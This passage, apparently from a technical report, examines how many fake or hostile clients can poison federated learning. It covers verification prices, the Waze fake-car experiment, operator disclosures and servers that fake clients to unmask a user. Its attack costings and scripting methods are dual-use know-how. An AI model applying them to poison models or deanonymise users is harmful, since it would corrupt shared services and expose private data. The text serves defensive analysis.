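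Meta's figures suggest that a low cap is practical. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that collected network statistics from nearly 100 million Android phones. It uses anonymous credentials, so the platform does not know which phone is reporting, and each phone runs the reporting job at most twice a day. The phone enforces this limit itself, so an attacker with a modified client could ignore it. A cap of two tokens per phone per day would limit the attacker too, without restricting honest phones. Federated learning needs more rounds and larger messages than these statistics, but a given phone rarely takes part more than once or twice a day.

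Meta's *Anonymous Credential Service* (2022) explains that dropping authentication to protect privacy would have let anyone inject false data. Meta's *De-identified authentication* (2022) reports that WhatsApp uses this credential service to collect technical data. These deployments show that anonymous admission works at scale, but not how many fake clients it keeps out.

Anonymity also makes misbehaviour harder to punish. *VeilFL* (2026) points out that when the server rejects several updates, it cannot tell whether several clients made one mistake each or one client returned under fresh presentations of the same credential. Any defence that keeps a record per client has the same difficulty. FoolsGold, for example, would have no update history to compare, because every update would seem to come from a new client. The server also cannot cancel tokens it has already issued to a hostile phone,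 because it does not know which tokens they are.

Newer designs replace the stack of tokens with one reusable credential. Samuel Schlesinger described one on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C in 2025. The phone holds a secret key k and computes a token F_k(i) for its i-th use, where F is a function whose output looks random to anyone without k. It sends the token with a proof that i is below the limit, which reveals neither k nor i. With a limit of ten there are only ten possible tokens, so an eleventh use must repeat one, which the server detects. *ARC Cryptography* (2026), a draft at the internet standards body IETF, specifies a credential with the same property. The draft expired in September 2026, and the IETF's tracker lists it as dead.

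A second design, Anonymous Credit Tokens, hides a counter inside the credential. The server can lower the counter after bad behaviour or refuse to renew the credential, without learning whose it is. This would let a federated server expel an anonymous client.

### A cap needs something scarce

A cap achieves little if an attacker can get more identities, as Maleki and colleagues noted about accounts. Mozilla argues that a rate limit has to rest on something an attacker cannot easily copy. OONI, a network of volunteers who measure internet censorship, likewise says its anonymous credentials make attacks harder, but it leaves full Sybil resistance to other measures, such as limits on registration.

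Mozilla's proposal, PACT, would let many organisations vouch for users. A company that sells a subscription, for example, could give each customer an endorsement, which the customer's browser would swap for a credential with an adjustable limit. To protect privacy, the party that sets the limit would not see who had vouched for the user. Every newcomer must therefore start with the same access, and Mozilla concludes that the operator has to set it to suit the weakest source it accepts. For a federated service, a fake identity then costs only as much as the cheapest accepted source, so accepting either an attested phone or a text message is no safer than accepting the text message alone.

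Mozilla wants several sources because it objects that device attestation gives manufacturers control over which software people may run. But it also calls phone numbers and email addresses "naturally scarce", which is doubtful for numbers that sell for a few cents. Whether they are scarce enough may depend on the kind of abuse. A spammer who needs a new account for every few hundred messages might give up at ten cents an account. Someone who wants to poison a model needs to send only one update a day from each account and can use the same accounts for months.

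An operator can also limit the total number of new clients, which works even if identities are free. If a service with a million honest clients admits at most 2,000 newcomers a day, at most 60,000 fakes can join in 30 days, which would be 5.7 per cent of the pool. But an attacker can fill the queue and keep honest newcomers out.

### What a verified account costs

Most online services ask a new user for a phone number and text a code to it. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index that tracks what vendors charge to receive that code on a buyer's behalf. The underlying study, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. It identified 17 vendors and uses the prices of four at a time.

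In the year to July 2025, the average price of a verification was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. By platform, the average price is $0.08 for Meta, $0.12 for Amazon, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, a co-author, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Jerusalem Post.

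A working account can cost more than its advertised price. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 per cent with another. If a vendor charges for failures, a $0.26 verification that works 21 per cent of the time costs an average of $1.24 per success. Much of the difference in success rates comes from the type of phone number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms recognise and block them. Numbers from physical SIM cards look like those of ordinary customers but require large banks of phones.

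These phone banks provide the study's closest evidence of what a phone farm costs. One SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so vendors recover its cost from the popular ones and charge little for the rest. A small federated service could therefore be cheap to attack, since fraudsters have already paid for the equipment.

Regulation can change the price of phone numbers, but this does not always help the operator of a service. Russia banned registration on behalf of third parties, and vendors stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025, but they kept selling numbers from other countries. Attackers can buy numbers wherever they are cheapest, so strict rules in Japan do little to protect a service that accepts numbers from any country.

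Email addresses offer even less protection. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) attributes a huge volume of fraudulent addresses to lax checks by the major email providers, and reports that open markets for fraudulent accounts have kept growing since December 2024.

### A test on a live service

The fake clients in poisoning experiments are simulated, but *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) tested enrolment on Waze, a navigation app that had about 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013. Like a federated learning server, Waze combines reports from phones it cannot inspect, but it uses them to estimate traffic speed rather than to train a model.

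One script registered 1,000 Waze accounts in a day. The newest version of the app required verification by text message, but the server still accepted requests in the format of older versions, which did not. A laptop could run only ten emulators at once, so the researchers put a proxy between their own phone and Waze, read the messages that the app sent, and wrote a short program that sent the same messages. One modest server then ran 1,000 virtual cars using 2 per cent of its processor.

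They drove all 1,000 cars at 15 miles per hour along a remote Texas highway in the middle of the night. A traffic jam appeared on Waze's map within five minutes and stayed for the full hour of the test, even though every car reported from the same internet address.

The researchers also worked out that Waze gave extra weight to the larger group when it combined conflicting speed reports. If three cars report 10 mph and two report 30 mph, the plain average is 18 mph, but their inferred formula gives 13.2 mph. An attacker whose fake cars outnumber the real ones would therefore have even more influence than under plain averaging. For safety, the researchers ran these tests on empty roads and simulated the fast cars too. They showed that Waze admitted a thousand fake cars and accepted their reports, but they did not test the fakes against real traffic.

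Wang and colleagues found that the same method exposed the server interfaces of Foursquare, Uber, Tinder and Yik Yak. These results are a decade old, and an app that now enforces attestation would reject such scripts. But most Android apps contain no code for Google's attestation services, so the method probably still works on many of them.

Waze responded mainly to a different part of the study, which showed that virtual cars could follow a real user. According to Sophos' *How to prevent snoops from stalking you in Waze with ghost drivers* (2016), the company said it had added safeguards and knew of no similar real-world attacks. The absence of known attacks is weak evidence, because the researchers' own jam went unchallenged.

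Wang and colleagues proposed limiting fake identities by checking that phones are physically near each other. Waze would occasionally ask one phone to broadcast a random Wi-Fi name and another to report the name it hears, which works reliably within 80 metres. Each successful check adds a link between the two phones in a graph. Scripted clients cannot pass this check with phones in real cars, so an attacker has to drive real phones around to connect fake identities to the honest part of the graph.

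In a simulation with 10,000 genuine users and 1,000 Sybils, an attacker needed at least 500 physical phones to make the detector no better than guessing. When the attacker had only one phone, the detector almost always ranked the Sybils as more suspicious than real users. The defence therefore meant that an attacker needed about one phone for every two Sybils, rather than none. It would also give the operator a record of who was near whom, which few federated services could justify.

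*Cybersecurity Threats in Connected and Automated Vehicles based Federated Learning Systems* (Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq, 2021) simulates cars that train a speed-prediction model through a roadside unit, which picks at most ten of them per round. One car can claim many identities to increase its chance of selection. Unlike phones, cars are limited in number by the space in the lane, so an attacker who claims more identities than the lane can hold reveals the attack.

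### Deposits and scores

Some projects that train language models on strangers' computers do not ask contributors to identify themselves. They can instead require a deposit, score each contribution, and confiscate the deposit of anyone who cheats.

A refundable deposit costs an undetected attacker as little per identity as it costs an honest contributor. If each identity must deposit $100 for a month, an attacker with 2,500 identities has to find $250,000, but at 5 per cent annual interest, holding that sum for the month costs only about $1,040. The deterrent is the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it. If the server catches one cheat in ten and keeps the deposit, each malicious identity loses $10 on average. The operator therefore needs evidence of the detection rate to estimate how much a deposit deters attackers.

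Scoring contributions can make the number of identities matter less. If a contributor's influence depends only on the amount of useful work, splitting that work among 100 identities does not increase that influence. Splitting does help under the median and Multi-Krum, because they count each identity once.

Scoring is also easier in open language-model training than in federated learning. When the training text is public, the organiser can repeat a random part of a contributor's work and compare the results. In federated learning the data stay on the phone, so the server cannot repeat the work. It can test whether an update improves the model on its own test data, but a backdoor that responds only to a rare trigger would barely change that score.

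### The price of 1 per cent and 20 per cent

The dilution formula converts the price of one identity into the price of reaching a given attacker fraction. The table uses the American average of $0.26 for a text verification. Its last column adds a separate attested phone for each identity, at an assumed $50 for a used one. The $1 rental in Mozaffari and colleagues' cost model lies between these two prices.

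| Honest clients | Attacker's target share | Fakes needed | Text verification only | With one phone per identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 102 | $27 | $5,100 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 2,500 | $650 | $126,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1.01 million | $263,000 | $51 million |
| 100 million | 20% | 25 million | $6.5 million | $1.26 billion |

At these prices, text verification alone protects neither pool. A student could afford enough fake clients to make up a fifth of the small pool, and a company or a government could do the same in the large one. Requiring a phone multiplies the cost by about 190, which makes the large pool too expensive for most attackers, but a determined criminal could still afford the small one. Without the phone requirement, a fifth of the small pool would cost only about $12,000 even at Japan's price of $4.93.

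The largest purchases might not be possible at the listed prices. Vendors stock millions of verifications for some countries, but not 25 million for one app. Demand also affects prices. The Cambridge researchers found that the price of Telegram verifications rose by an average of 12 per cent, and that of WhatsApp verifications by 15 per cent, in the month before national elections.

Other effects make attacks cheaper. If honest phones are available 5 per cent of the time and the attacker's phones are always available, the attacker needs only 125 phones, which cost about $6,300, to make up a fifth of the clients available from the small pool. A phone farm can also rent the same phones to customers attacking different services. If a hundred customers share the cost, each pays $0.50 per phone, and a fifth of the small pool costs $1,900, including the text messages.

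An operator can also reverse the calculation. An attacker with a budget B, facing h honest clients and a price c per identity, can reach a share of at most

B/(B + c × h)

If text verification is the only check, an attacker with a million dollars can buy 3.7 per cent of a pool with 100 million honest clients. If each identity also needs its own phone, a million dollars buys 0.02 per cent and a hundred million buys 2 per cent. With only 10,000 honest clients, a million dollars buys two-thirds of the pool even when every identity needs a phone. Small services therefore cannot rely on the price of fake identities, and have to know their members or limit how fast the pool grows.

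The formula assumes that the attacker pays the market price. The XCPE botnet's operators already controlled its boxes, so adding another fake client to one would have cost them almost nothing. Someone with a leaked attestation key does not need to buy phones, and a hospital that turns hostile already has its certificate.

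## What operators disclose and experts estimate

The companies that run federated learning are better placed to see how many hostile clients turn up than anyone working from the prices an attacker would pay, but none of the operators discussed here has published a count. Most discussion of real systems relies instead on two estimates by Shejwalkar and colleagues. They argued in 2021 that an attacker could realistically control up to about 0.1 per cent of clients for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker feeds false data to an app that trains normally. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the device and writes the update directly, which does more damage but is harder to do on many devices.

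### Where the two estimates come from

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute both figures to earlier publications and "discussion among FL experts", and neither is a measurement. They cite three sources. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's system, and its paragraph on hostile devices contains no percentage. The others are a broad 2019 survey of the field and a document from a workshop Google held in 2020.

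The three sources are not independent of each other or of the estimate. Two of the estimate's four authors, Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage, worked at Google, whose Gboard keyboard is the main example. Kairouz is also the first author of the survey, and Ramage co-wrote the description of the system. Google's engineers probably know more than anyone else about attacks on Gboard, so these ties don't make the figures wrong, but outsiders cannot check what the experts based them on.

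Shejwalkar and colleagues also argue that controlling many real devices is expensive and difficult. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and root them, rent access to an undetected botnet, or build a new one by compromising a popular app or software library. The attacker must then stay hidden from Android's malware scanner and attestation checks, and may need engineers to keep rewriting the malicious code because the app and its training tasks change often. Someone with that much control over phones could instead steal passwords, commit bank or advertising fraud, or demand ransoms.

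The last point is weaker than it looks, because a botnet's owner can run advertising fraud on a million devices and at the same time rent them to someone who wants to poison a model. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves suggest that a company might want to make a competitor's service slightly worse.

Botnet counts offer a rough check. By Google's figure, the largest recent botnet held about 0.33 per cent of Android devices, 33 times the 0.01 per cent estimated for model poisoning. Most of those devices were TV boxes, so the estimate could still hold for a phone keyboard, but it seems too low to apply to every kind of device.

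### What happened at those fractions

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated attacks at these fractions on FEMNIST, CIFAR10 and Purchase. The table gives the model's accuracy when the server simply averages the updates.

| Data set | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
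| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Data poisoning lowered accuracy by at most two points and model poisoning by up to ten. The FEMNIST figures are uncertain, because a later passage of the same paper gives losses of about five points for data poisoning and two for model poisoning. When the server used Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or norm bounding (another name for norm clipping), no attack at these fractions lowered accuracy by more than one point.

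The results for plain averaging are less reassuring than they look, because each figure is the best accuracy the model reached during training. A single hostile update can destroy an averaged model. When 0.01 per cent of clients are hostile, a cohort of 50 contains one about once in 200 rounds, or two or three times in the 500 rounds of FEMNIST training. The figures for model poisoning therefore partly reflect how much the model had learned before the first hostile update arrived. For CIFAR10, the simulated pool had 1,000 clients, so 0.01 per cent is a tenth of a client and can only be an average over many rounds or runs.

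A real service would receive malicious updates more often because its cohorts are larger. If 0.01 per cent of clients are malicious, a cohort of 300 phones contains at least one attacker in 3 per cent of rounds, and a cohort of 5,000 does in 39 per cent. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that larger cohorts make plain averaging more vulnerable.

Their results with a defence are stronger evidence. In one test, 0.1 per cent of clients, ten times the share the researchers consider realistic, tried to poison the model for 5,000 rounds. Models protected by Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean were unaffected, and those protected by norm bounding lost less than five points of accuracy. Norm bounding takes about as much computing as plain averaging, whereas the computing for Multi-Krum grows with the square of the cohort, which makes it a heavy load with thousands of phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues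 also recommend limiting how much data each client may contribute, which made data poisoning almost harmless in their tests.

These tests cover only attacks that lower the model's overall accuracy. An attacker who wants the model to make one particular mistake may need far fewer clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention earlier work in which a single attacker made an averaged model misclassify one chosen example every time.

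### The same percentage in a smaller service

Device cost limits how many devices an attacker can get, but it limits the attacker's share of clients only when the service is large. The table uses the $25 phone.

| Honest clients | Devices that make up 0.01% | Price of those devices | Share reached with 1,000 devices ($25,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100,000 | $2.5 million | 0.0001% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | $25,000 | 0.01% |
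| 100,000 | 10 | $250 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | $25 | 9% |

An attacker would need 100,000 hacked phones to control 0.01 per cent of a keyboard's billion users, and it is reasonable to doubt that anyone would go to such trouble. In an app with 10,000 users, the same share is one phone. The estimate for data poisoning, 0.1 per cent, allows for a million hostile people among a billion users but only ten among 10,000, and ten people who dislike an app can feed it false data without hacking anything.

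Shejwalkar and colleagues give the same percentages for all cross-device services, which they define as having between about a thousand and ten billion clients. In a service with a thousand clients, 0.1 per cent is one client.

The percentages also leave out fake clients, because Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already keeps them out. To illustrate the problem of fake accounts, they cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion of them that year. This is one of the few large counts of fakes that any operator has disclosed. It covers only removed accounts, so it doesn't measure how many fakes survived or how many could have joined a training round.

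Mozaffari and colleagues, including Houmansadr, who also worked on the 2021 estimate, replied in 2024 that attackers who compromise real clients and attackers who add fake ones both exist but threaten different services. On services such as Gboard, Siri and WeBank, they say, an attacker has to compromise real clients and can control less than 1 per cent of all clients. They expect fake clients to be easy to add on poorly protected platforms and in models trained on the users of social networks such as Facebook or Twitter, and there they assume shares above 10 per cent. Their hybrid attack, which needs only one real device, falls between the two. This division is sensible, but it rests on the researchers' judgement of each service's protections, which they did not test.

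### Later estimates

No published measurement appears to have replaced the 2021 figures. *BadSampler* (2024), a paper on a new poisoning attack, takes its realistic settings from earlier work. Mouri and colleagues (2026) tested malicious shares from 1 to 30 per cent. The smallest is 100 times the 2021 estimate for attacks that take over real devices, as their malware does. In a simulated pool of 10,000 clients, with a defence called SignGuard, the model's accuracy fell by 22 points when 5 per cent of clients (500) were malicious and by 73 points when 20 per cent (2,000) were. These results matter to an operator only if an attacker could control that many clients.

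Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, reassessed the published attacks under more practical conditions. Several lost much of their effect or damaged the model so visibly that an operator would notice. Chen and colleagues also argue, again because of the cost of running a botnet, that a small share of compromised clients fits real services better than the 20 to 50 per cent that many attacks need.

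They calculate that if a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have at least four selected in 99 per cent of rounds. They also put the chance of attacking in five successive rounds at 0.001 per cent, which is right for one particular client, but an attacker usually has several. An attacker who controls 20 of the 100 has at least one selected in 90 per cent of rounds, and in five successive rounds about 61 per cent of the time.

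### What Google, Meta and Apple have published

The 2019 paper by Bonawitz and colleagues describes a system that had already run on tens of millions of phones. Google wanted phones to take part anonymously, so it could not identify clients by their users' accounts. Instead, it used Android's attestation to keep out devices and apps that were not genuine. Bonawitz and colleagues write that this gives "some protection" against poisoning by compromised devices. They leave content farms, where people use ordinary phones to steer a model, outside the scope of the paper. Google's design therefore checked whether clients were genuine, but not whether they had separate owners.

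The server typically chose a few hundred phones per round from as many as tens of thousands of waiting phones. It used reservoir sampling, which gives each waiting phone the same chance of being chosen. This supports the sampling claim, but only for waiting phones. A phone could join only while idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. Ordinary users' phones mostly meet those conditions at night, whereas a rack of phones can meet them all day.

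Google's server recorded how many devices it accepted and rejected in each round. Even if Google published those totals, you could not work out the number of fake devices from them, because the server also rejects phones when it already has enough. The system kept individual updates only in memory so that nobody inside the data centre could steal a log of them. This protects users, but it meant Google could not search old updates for signs of poisoning.

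Meta described its own system in *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), which reports training a next-word prediction model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. Here too, the server rejects a phone when no training task needs it. The threat model for Papaya's secure aggregation is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the rules but tries to learn what it can. It does not cover hostile clients.

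In one test of Papaya, the server received a million client updates and changed the model after every 100. If 0.01 per cent of the updates had been hostile, 100 poisoned updates would have reached the model, spread over about 10,000 changes. The same percentage produced only two or three poisoned updates in the FEMNIST simulation by Shejwalkar and colleagues. Papaya also gives more weight to clients that trained on more examples. A hostile client could claim a very large number of examples, so the server needs a limit on data like the one Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend.

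Srinivas and colleagues describe Meta's later system for collecting statistics, concentrating on what the phone can verify about the server. Before a phone sends anything, it checks an attestation from the server's TEE that shows what program will process the data. The phone also decides which queries to answer. They give no figure for how many clients Meta believes to be hostile, and their discussion of faulty clients covers lost connections and interrupted jobs.

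Huba and colleagues at Meta report that Apple selects clients by a passive, random process, while at Google and Meta the server chooses them. If the phone itself makes the random choice, a modified phone could join every time. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google, reports that Apple encrypts updates with new keys each round, combines them in memory and adds noise for privacy. It also reports that Apple has not published the code for either the phone or the server. Neither paper gives a rate of fake or hostile clients.

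All these disclosures describe what each company designed its system to prevent, but not how often attackers got through. A count of clients rejected as fake would help but would not settle the question. Suppose a million clients try to enrol and the operator rejects 20,000, all of them fake. If the check catches 90 per cent of fakes, about 2,200 others got in and make up 0.2 per cent of the pool. If it catches only 10 per cent, 180,000 got in and make up 18 per cent. The operator would also have to publish the detection rate and separate the fakes from honest phones that failed the check.

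### Cross-silo groups

The 2021 percentages cannot apply to cross-silo groups, which have at most about 100 members, because one hostile member would be at least about 1 per cent of the group. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that members of such groups sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software, so a poisoning attack would require several parties to risk a breach of contract, or one to hack another and risk prosecution. Large data breaches do happen, but they describe these as short-lived thefts and argue that model poisoning needs lasting control of a member's systems.

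They did test data poisoning by the members' customers. In a simulation with 50 organisations, hostile customers gave false data either to a few organisations or evenly to all of them. The effect was negligible even under plain averaging, because honest data far outweighed the false data. This supports the view that a bank need not worry much about a few lying customers. A dishonest bank is a greater concern, since a single hostile member could ruin the averaged model in Tertulino and colleagues' hospital simulation.

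Chen and colleagues compare 14 federated learning frameworks and simulators, and list no guarantee against poisoning for 11 of them. One of the 11 is WeBank's FATE, an open-source framework that companies can use to train models together. They list it as combining updates by averaging and protecting privacy with encryption and secure aggregation. The other three, IBM's framework, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower, include robust aggregation rules such as Krum, but this does not show that anyone uses them.

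FATE's design fits a group whose members rely on contracts, but if a member cheats, the software has no built-in rule to limit the damage. Chen and colleagues compared features, so their work cannot show how often members have cheated.

### When the server invents the clients

A dishonest server can also use fake clients to expose one user's data. Secure aggregation protects a user only if the sum the server sees includes other real users. Eichner and colleagues describe how a server could defeat this protection by simulating every client except its target. If all the simulated clients send zero, the sum is what the target sent. In Papaya, which adds up 100 updates at a time, 99 simulated clients would be enough. Huba and colleagues left differential privacy, which would have limited what the sum reveals, for future work.

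Having clients add noise doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each of 100 clients adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in the sum then has a standard deviation of 10, which hides any one client well. If 99 of the clients are fake and add no noise, the sum contains only the target's noise, with a standard deviation of 1.

Eichner and colleagues move the protection into TEEs on the server, in five steps.

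1. The phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of the only computations that may ever use them.
2. A program called the ledger, which runs in a TEE, holds the decryption keys and tracks how the data are used.
3. The phone checks, by attestation and published source code, that the server runs the expected programs.
4. Other TEEs process the data and keep every intermediate result encrypted.
5. Before releasing a result, they limit each client's contribution and add enough noise to hide any one client.

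The noise no longer depends on other clients, so the privacy guarantee holds even if every other user is fake. The design relies on the TEEs working instead of a bound on the attacker fraction. Eichner and colleagues do not cover physical attacks on the hardware or side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing or memory access. They first published the design in 2024, and a revision in March 2025 added stronger outside verification.

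The same arrangement could also help against malicious clients, because a program inside a TEE can read individual updates without showing them to the operator. In principle, it could then apply a robust aggregation rule, which secure aggregation normally prevents.

A TEE can expose a client's data if the server can restart it from an old saved state. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) examine DP-FTRL, a training method that links the noise in each round to the noise in earlier rounds so that less is needed overall. A dishonest server could save the TEE's state and run the same round twice with the same noise. The first run includes the target and fake clients that send zero. If the target's value is 2 and the noise is 5.3, the result is 7.3. The second run includes only the fake clients, so the result is 5.3, and the difference between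 the two results is the target's value.

Takagi and Hasegawa, of LY Corporation in Japan, prevent this by having clients audit each round. The program in the TEE keeps a chain of records, each containing a fingerprint of the one before, and in every round it randomly picks the auditors for the next. An auditor signs only if the program is the right one and the auditor has not already approved a different round from the same point in the chain. The round continues only if enough auditors sign. If the server tries to run the round a second time, honest auditors refuse to sign.

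Takagi and Hasegawa set the number of auditors so that the chance of a successful attack over 10,000 rounds is at most one in 100 million. With 10 per cent of clients hostile and another 10 per cent dropping out, 129 auditors are enough. If 86 of them must sign, two versions of the same round would need 172 signatures, so at least 43 auditors would have to sign both, but on average only about 13 are hostile.

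Audits put little load on each client. An audit involves about 5 kilobytes of evidence and a 64-byte reply. With ten million clients, 10,000 rounds need about 1.3 million audits, so most phones would never do one.

The scheme works less well when few clients are available. The server proposes the candidates from whom the program picks, so it can include every hostile client. If only half the clients are online, hostile clients that make up a tenth of the pool can make up a fifth of the candidates, and the program then needs more auditors.

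Takagi and Hasegawa also have to assume a limit on the share of hostile clients. They rely on a registry of clients' keys, which certifies that hostile clients make up no more than a set share of the list. But they also assume that only the attacker can tell hostile clients from honest ones, so the registry would have to certify a share that it cannot measure. Users could not simply accept the operator's enrolment checks as evidence, because the operator may be the one creating the hostile clients.
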